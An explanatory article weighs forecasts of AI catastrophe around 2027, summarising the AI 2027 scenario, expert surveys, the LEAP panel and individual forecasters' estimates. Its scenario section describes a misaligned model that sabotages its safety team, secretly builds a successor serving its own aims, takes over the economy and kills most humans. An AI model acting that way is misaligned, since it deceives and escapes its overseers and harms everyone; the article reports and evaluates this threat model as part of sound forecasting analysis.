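# Are forecasts of AI catastrophe around 2027 credible?

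## Establish what the 2027 forecasts claim

Some AI researchers and forecasters expect that in or around 2027 AI systems will become able to do AI research without people, and will soon build systems that exceed human ability in nearly every field. Some of them also fear that people would then lose control of these systems and, in the worst case, die out. The forecast's date and much of its fame come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published online on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them readable, and Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, did much of the work on dates.

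Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, recounts the prediction and puts the chance of it coming true at around 6%.

### The scenario

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-0 to Agent-5. In mid-2025, AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) are impressive but unreliable, and they matter mainly to programmers. By the end of 2025, OpenBrain is focusing on AI that speeds up AI research, because automating its own research can help it get ahead of its rivals. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (its discovery of better ways to build and train models) 50% faster than it would be without AI. Later that year, China brings its AI researchers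 into a single national effort, and the American job market for junior programmers falls into turmoil.

In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. In February China steals its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and the theft intensifies the arms race between China and the United States. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a "superhuman coder", and runs 200,000 copies of it, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments need computing power and people have to judge which ones are worth running. By June most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, and each copy is better at AI research than any person. Together, 300,000 copies make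 a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Forecasters use the term "intelligence explosion" for this feedback loop, in which AI improves AI research and so produces better AI.

Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has left it with aims that differ from the ones OpenBrain specified. The safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work, someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 secretly builds Agent-5 to serve its own interests. By December Agent-5 is advising the most powerful people in Washington. It later gains control of the economy, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain slows down somewhat, switches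 to a safer way of building its models and, with some luck, produces a superintelligence that does what people want.

Lifland discussed how literally to take the scenario in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He and his co-authors tried to choose what they thought most likely on the large points, such as the timing, the misalignment and the government's involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs have in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The team thought the race ending was the more likely of the two. They added the other partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were, and partly to find out what success would require. For a while they tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two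 or three months, but they could not produce one that seemed realistic to them.

### Three claims under one date

"AI 2027" makes at least three predictions, each with a different date, though public debate often treats them as one: that a capability arrives, that society is very different as a result, and that a catastrophe occurs. Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. At the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander expected most of the economy to be automated by about 2029 and wrote that a misaligned AI could move against humans "as early as 2030". Lifland explained the gap in the AXRP interview by saying that the AIs are in no rush and wait until they are sure they could survive without people. So even in the darker ending, people hand power to a system they can no longer check in 2027, but there are no mass deaths that year.

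The point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, needs its own date because it could pass well before anyone saw any harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, uses the term in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). His forecasts show why the claims need separate probabilities. He puts the full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below even odds, and calls the loss of control in the same year realistic "although unlikely". Other people accept rapid technical progress but doubt that the world would change as fast. Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risk, spoke of an "enormous inertia in the real world" in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

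### Milestones and measures

Forecasters used to argue about when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would arrive, but the term has so many meanings that two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the date. The AI Futures Project now uses narrower milestones. The definitions below come from three of its publications: *AI Futures Model* (2025) and two forecasts, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). The last column matches each milestone to the nearest point in the 2025 story, which mostly used other names.

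| Milestone | Meaning | Nearest point in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | March 2027, Agent-3 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | September 2027, Agent-4 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About November 2027, Agent-5 |
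| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Around the end of 2027 |

A SAR differs from an AC mostly in its "research taste", the skill of choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AC lets a company carry out its experiments faster, but people still decide which to run. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence more exactly, as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Nobody has a way to measure such gaps, though, and the project calls its translation from research skill to general ability very rough.

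Arguments about when these milestones will arrive often use four measures. The first, effective compute, combines the two main sources of progress. It is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, called compute, multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with three times the compute, and new algorithms achieve the same ability with half the arithmetic, effective compute grows sixfold.

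The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. In the AI Futures Project's model the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

ECI = a + b × log(effective compute)

Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore adds the same number of points, so a steady yearly gain on the index means that effective compute is growing exponentially. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues set the current score in their model at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

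Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. A coding uplift of 2, which was Kokotajlo's central estimate in August, means that engineers program twice as fast. He thought an AC would correspond to an uplift of about 20. Pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier period. It rises by much less than uplift does because human labour is only one of the things that progress depends on.

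In *AI 2027*, Agent-3's vast workforce of programmers speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4, but overall progress by less. *AI 2027* estimates in a footnote that about half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more compute. If the algorithmic half runs four times as fast and the compute half runs as before, the overall speedup is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which the footnote gives as "roughly 2x".

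Lifland and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is a much larger claim than that its staff had become 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's safety policy is also based on the overall pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

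### Why the likeliest year is not the expected one

The median of a forecast is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely date. The two are the same in a symmetrical forecast, but forecasts of AI are lopsided because an event can come decades later than expected but only a little earlier. Here is an invented forecast with that shape.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
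|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% | 3% |
| 2027 | 17% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 15% | 51% |
| 2030 | 10% | 61% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 81% |
| Later or never | 19% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, and the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Someone with this forecast could honestly set a story in 2027 while putting an 80% probability on a later date.

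The AI 2027 team was in a similar position. When it published the scenario, 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year for the intelligence explosion, but his median had slipped to 2028, and other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander told readers of his blog to think of the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". Lifland's August 2026 forecast was far more lopsided than the invented one. He gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% only by October 2070.

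Part of the reason for the long tail is that delays add up. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, AI Futures Project's reply to critics, uses a hypothetical 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. An author who always picks the most likely next event will leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A scenario written this way therefore tends to move faster than real events.

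### The dispute over the title

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030". On 22 November Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword, "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later, which readers could not have known from the title alone. At the end of December the group released a new forecasting model, and newspapers took it for a retreat. The Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Its article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, but compared that guess with new dates in the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It also noted that the update gave no date for the destruction of humanity, so "doom" was a poor description of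 what the group had revised.

The AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). The group wrote that it had never been confident of 2027 and that several outlets had compared the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one. Some had also mistaken the default results on the group's website, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a much shorter delay than the seven years between 2027 and 2034.

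The authors were right about the statistics, but their case on the title is weaker. They half admitted this when they conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. The title is the most prominent part of a forecast, and *AI 2027* named a year that the lead author already considered less likely than not. Alexander said at the launch that they kept 2027 partly because it would be annoying to change. It is fair to complain that the title made these things sound closer than the authors expected, but unfair to say that they predicted the end of the world for 2027 and then took it back.

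### What the current forecasts assume

Lifland and colleagues have since revised their dates again, returning to 2027 in November 2026. They all now think a SAR will more likely than not arrive that year, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group had been unclear about this assumption until August 2026, when it admitted that its published materials implied the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some members had assumed there would be none. It decided to forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

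The condition matters for predicting what will actually happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 25% chance that governments or companies slow progress enough to delay it past the end of the year. The chance that a SAR arrives in 2027 is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. The authors are calling for a pause, so they hope the condition will not hold.

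The forecast of an AI catastrophe around 2027 depends on a chain of claims. The first is that AI takes over AI research in or close to 2027. The second is that superintelligence follows within months, which requires the feedback loop to keep accelerating, though it could run short of computing power or ideas. The third is that superintelligence leads to catastrophe, which requires the systems to have harmful aims and people to fail to stop them. All of this also has to happen on the dates given. AI 2027 puts the decisive mistake in late 2027 and the deaths in 2030.

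## Read the surveys of AI researchers

The AI Futures Project is a small group, and its forecasts would be more credible if AI researchers in general expected something similar. The largest survey of researchers' expectations is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied between 5 and 24 October 2023. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results two years later.

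That was 15% of the people they contacted. A low response rate biases the results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, perhaps because they already worry about AI. To limit this, Grace and colleagues paid respondents and gave few hints in the invitation about what the survey covered. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so the survey does not seem to have attracted mainly people who were already worried about AI. But it also means that most respondents, though experts at building AI, were estimating something they had not thought about at length.

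The central question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to consider only whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would use them, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. Because "every task" includes physical work such as surgery and wiring a house, HLMI is a harder target than TED-AI, which covers only cognitive work. Anyone who gives HLMI some chance of arriving by a certain year should therefore give TED-AI at least roughly the same chance.

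### How the answers became one date

Half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve that starts near zero today and rises over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of points. This is a standard family of lopsided curves with a long tail. They then averaged all the curves, year by year:

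P(HLMI by year t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability of HLMI by year t on respondent i's curve, and n is the number of people whose answers went into the estimate, 1,714. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

In 2023, before any of the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a broad sample of AI researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2027. Anyone who cites their 2047 date against the 2027 forecasts should mention this figure too. It is far below the probability the AI Futures Project now claims, but too high to dismiss the idea as a few enthusiasts' fantasy.

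The 10% chance for 2027 is an average, and the typical researcher may have given a different figure. A panel of ten people would average 10% if everyone put the chance at 10%, but also if one person were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2027 and the other nine were certain that it wouldn't. The real answers varied widely, so a minority with very early dates may account for much of the early part of the curve. The gamma curves fitted to each person's answers also always reach 100% eventually, so they can represent someone who thinks HLMI may never come only by placing some of the probability far in the future.

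Grace and colleagues had asked nearly the same questions before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in 2016, when the 50% date was 2061. In the 2022 round, with 738 respondents, it was 2060. It then moved thirteen years closer, to 2047, in little over a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues had also widened the sample from two venues to six, but respondents from the two original venues held much the same views as everyone else, so the change of sample does not explain the jump. AI researchers' opinions evidently changed a lot and might change as much again, so the 2047 date is a weak guide to what they think now.

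### Every task and every job

In a second version of the question, respondents estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged forecast gives a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for HLMI.

In all three rounds, the forecast dates for the two milestones were more than sixty years apart, but they should be about the same. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job. If there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, there should be at least a 50% chance of full automation by then.

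Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work, and then about even harder jobs, probably made respondents aware of obstacles they had not considered when asked about "every task" in the abstract. Some people may also think that a job involves more than its tasks.

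A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the number of years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away (about 2040), while those who were given years and asked for the probability put it 34 years away (about 2057). As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own field had come towards human level since they joined it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years.

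If wording alone can move a date by decades, the survey cannot settle whether something happens in 2027 or 2032. It can still inform the larger disagreement, because even the wording that produced earlier dates put a 50% chance of human-level AI at around 2040, so no version made it more likely than not by 2027.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

More recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to the same people every month or so, so researchers can see whether individuals change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

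LEAP draws on a broader group of experts than the survey of AI authors does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second set of questions: 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 researchers from policy think tanks. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the groups, so this mixture probably doesn't explain the cautious forecasts.

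In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists considered three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI has improved little and is still only a capable assistant. In the "rapid" scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. It outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The "moderate" scenario lies between them. On average, panelists gave 28% to slow and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

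The experts were estimating what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality, but many readers took these numbers for probabilities. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that the experts gave the technology leaders' timeline only a 23% chance of coming true. Two panelists could both enter 23% for the "rapid" scenario while disagreeing about how likely it is. One is sure that opinion will be divided and that 23% will choose "rapid", and may think truly rapid progress very unlikely. The other sees a 20% chance of a world so transformed that 95% of the panel will choose "rapid" and an 80% chance of a world in which only 5% will, which gives an expected share of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23%.

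The Forecasting Research Institute's own report made the same mistake at first. Readers pointed it out, and the institute corrected the wording there and in its post *Introducing LEAP*. The 23% figure still suggests that the panel took the rapid scenario seriously, but nobody can convert it into a probability without knowing what each panelist had in mind. It also concerns 2030, so it would be a generous upper estimate for 2027. One panelist, whom Gizmodo quoted, thought the timetable was too short for any technology: "Radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years."

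The second and third waves covered science and the spread of AI through society. The fourth covered AI research itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that this subject was chosen because some experts believe AI could cause an explosion of capabilities by improving its own development. Later waves covered security, the economy and robotics. The fifth, published in February 2026, also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary sounded more bullish than its full report.

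The eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026) included the most useful question for estimating when human-level AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as a person. In most respects this is an easier target than TED-AI, which has to equal the top experts.

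The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. The institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that date applies only if the panel does come to agree before 2100. Without that condition, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, and it reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the medians of two separate questions may not match any one person's beliefs. The dates are also for when most of the panel would agree, which could be some time after the system arrives if the experts are hard to convince.

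Even with these allowances, the panel and the AI Futures Project disagree widely. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows progress. The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 of something mostly easier to achieve.

### Comparing the dates

The table compares these dates with those from an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, for which Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013.

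| Survey | Answers collected | Milestone | 10% date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | HLMI, by an earlier definition | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | June–August 2022 | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 8 | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039 | 2050 |

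The rows describe different events, so the last column doesn't show how opinion changed over time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* pointed out that earlier surveys often used a less demanding idea of human-level AI, which should have produced earlier dates. No row describes the milestone that matters most to *AI 2027*, a system that can do AI research without people. A company could build such a system long before machines could wire houses or replace every office worker, so a researcher could, without contradiction, expect automated AI research in 2028 and HLMI in 2047.

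The calculations differ as well. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is the median of the respondents' own 50% dates. The mean of the same dates is 2081, because a few people gave very distant years. The 2047 in the table is the year when an average of whole probability curves crosses 50%. Taking the median and averaging the curves could easily give different dates for the same set of answers.

Experts can also disagree widely around a median. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up 51% of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast made up the other 49%. When they asked what share of revenue from newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the top quarter of experts expected a majority and the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. "Experts expect AGI in 2050" would be a misleading summary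 of a group this divided, even if 2050 were its median forecast.

Who responds to a survey can affect the results more than how the questions are worded. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in the group's own 2025 survey, the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. That is twenty years earlier than LEAP's date for AGI, though the milestone is at least as demanding. People who fill in a questionnaire from a group known for short timelines probably share some of its outlook. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, similarly warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. LEAP avoids some of this bias by choosing its panel in advance, but someone still has to decide who counts as an expert.

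When a 10% date passes without HLMI, it is also easy to conclude wrongly that the forecast failed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, and its absence is hardly evidence against them, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten. The same will be true of the 2027 date if that year ends without HLMI.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

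The 2027 forecasts also depend on superintelligence following quickly, and the surveyed researchers were more doubtful about this. Grace and colleagues described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

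HLMI is a more advanced starting point than the automated AI research in *AI 2027*, so respondents should have found a two-year gap easier to accept. The typical respondent therefore seems to have doubted both the date of the first step and the speed of the second.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Although 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group gave the worst outcome at least 5%.

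Each respondent also saw one of three questions that mentioned extinction more directly, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The highest figure came from the version that specified a failure to control advanced AI, while a version that allowed any cause produced 47%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster of that kind cannot be more likely than an AI disaster from any cause. Different people answered the two versions and the gap is small, but it is one more reason not to treat such figures as precise.

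These figures cover futures in which people survive without power as well as human extinction, though they are often quoted as forecasts of extinction alone. They also do not indicate when a catastrophe would happen. Someone who expects HLMI in 2090 and a 10% risk afterwards counts the same as someone who expects HLMI next year with the same risk. Multiplying the median 5% by the pooled 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 gives a 0.5% chance that HLMI arrives by 2027 and leads to an extremely bad outcome at some later time. This calculation assumes that an early arrival would be no more dangerous than a late one.

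Other samples have given lower numbers. In the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which machine-learning researchers answered in 2019, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. In the same research, college graduates gave estimates of the risk that were almost a million times lower after seeing examples of the odds of rare events. The result shows that most people's answers to this sort of question are easily swayed, though AI researchers' answers may be less so because they are used to numbers.

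Still, respondents to the 2023 survey took seriously the underlying problem that an advanced AI might give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. A small majority (54%) called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field. They were less sure that AI would seek power, as it does in the catastrophe in *AI 2027*. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

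LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, comes closest to a dated forecast of the catastrophe itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a catastrophe means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities:

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
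|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median forecast of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, with no assumption about AI progress. The panel thus considered mass deaths in 2030, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, very unlikely, even if AI matches or surpasses the best people by then.

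The table also shows that the panel thought rapid progress was much more dangerous than slow progress. The institute describes the increase in risk as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high. The panelists' explanation was that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which is also one of the main worries in *AI 2027*. However, the question defines catastrophe only by deaths, so a loss of control in 2027 would not by itself count as one.

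Another answer from this wave is relevant to the assumption that nobody slows development. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Such a restriction might not delay an intelligence explosion much, because a company could still use the unreleased model for its own research.

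The panel's picture of rapid AI progress differs greatly from the one in *AI 2027*. In the tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress had been rapid by 2030. That is more than double the recent rate of about 2% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). But it is very mild compared with Scott Alexander's expectation that most of the economy would be automated by around 2029, two decades earlier. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do, and less because they differed on how soon it would arrive.

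So faster progress alone would not persuade the panel of the AI Futures Project's view. Many panelists could accept a much earlier date for human-level AI and still expect bottlenecks to reduce its effects. They may be right about the bottlenecks, or they may not have fully imagined what the rapid scenario describes.

### How old the answers are

All of these surveys predate November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts back to 2027. The 2,778 AI authors answered in October 2023, more than three years ago, although the journal's publication date makes their answers look recent. LEAP's question about AGI closed in May 2026, and the tenth wave closed in July.

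Survey forecasts can become outdated within a few months. In the eighth wave, panelists predicted AI models' "time horizon" as measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted in its write-up. Most of the progress the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts' forecasts over the previous 18 months had generally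 underestimated the pace of progress.

The same people would probably give earlier dates today, but perhaps not much earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends repeated surveys of a fixed panel to tell real changes of mind from noise, and LEAP has one such comparison. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Over those nine months, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

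## Weigh individual forecasters by their records

Surveys count every answer equally, whether or not the person has been right about AI before. Another approach is to give more weight to people whose earlier predictions came true. This works for weather forecasters, who make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. AI forecasters have much shorter records, mostly about test scores and revenue, and those with good records still disagree about 2027.

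### Who expects what

Paul Christiano has worked on AI safety longer than most. He helped invent the method that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), released on 16 November, he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in the same period closer to 10% than to 1%.

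The one-third figure assumes no slowdown, while the 10% figure allows that developers may take precautions. If they proceed at full speed, Christiano thinks the risk is "significantly more than" 10%. He puts it near 50% over three years if the companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

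Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, had announced his own change of mind three days earlier. At the start of 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, "but plausibly as early as next year". The second milestone is roughly TED-AI, a step below superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it, although the essay's subtitle uses the word "superintelligence".

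Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He spoke with Daniel Kokotajlo on 27 November in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The introduction puts Erdil's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at around 20%. In the conversation he said 10–20% over the next three years, compared with more than 50% for Kokotajlo. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects substantial progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

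Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He would be surprised "but not shocked" if nobody slowed development and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only one possibility.

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a bit less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. This is his latest published figure, and it came before METR reported on Anthropic. He warned that his guesses were "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning he might give a different number if he thought about it again.

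The AI companies' own statements are harder to pin down. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but only some of its statements imply a probability above 50%, according to Redwood Research. Greenblatt expects the prediction to have been clearly falsified by mid-2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts at least a 60% chance on AI that can train its own successor without people by the end of 2028, according to daily.dev's summary of his newsletter. gentic.news' *Anthropic's Jack Clark* puts his figure for the end of 2027 at about 30%. In October 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced a target of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, without attaching a probability. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given about even odds of AGI by 2030.

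| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About 1/3 | No slowdown |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% | None; higher without precautions |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | 10–20% | None stated |
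| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | Somewhat below 50% | None stated |
| Clark | 2026 | AI trains its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% or more | None stated |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | A bit below 30% | None stated |

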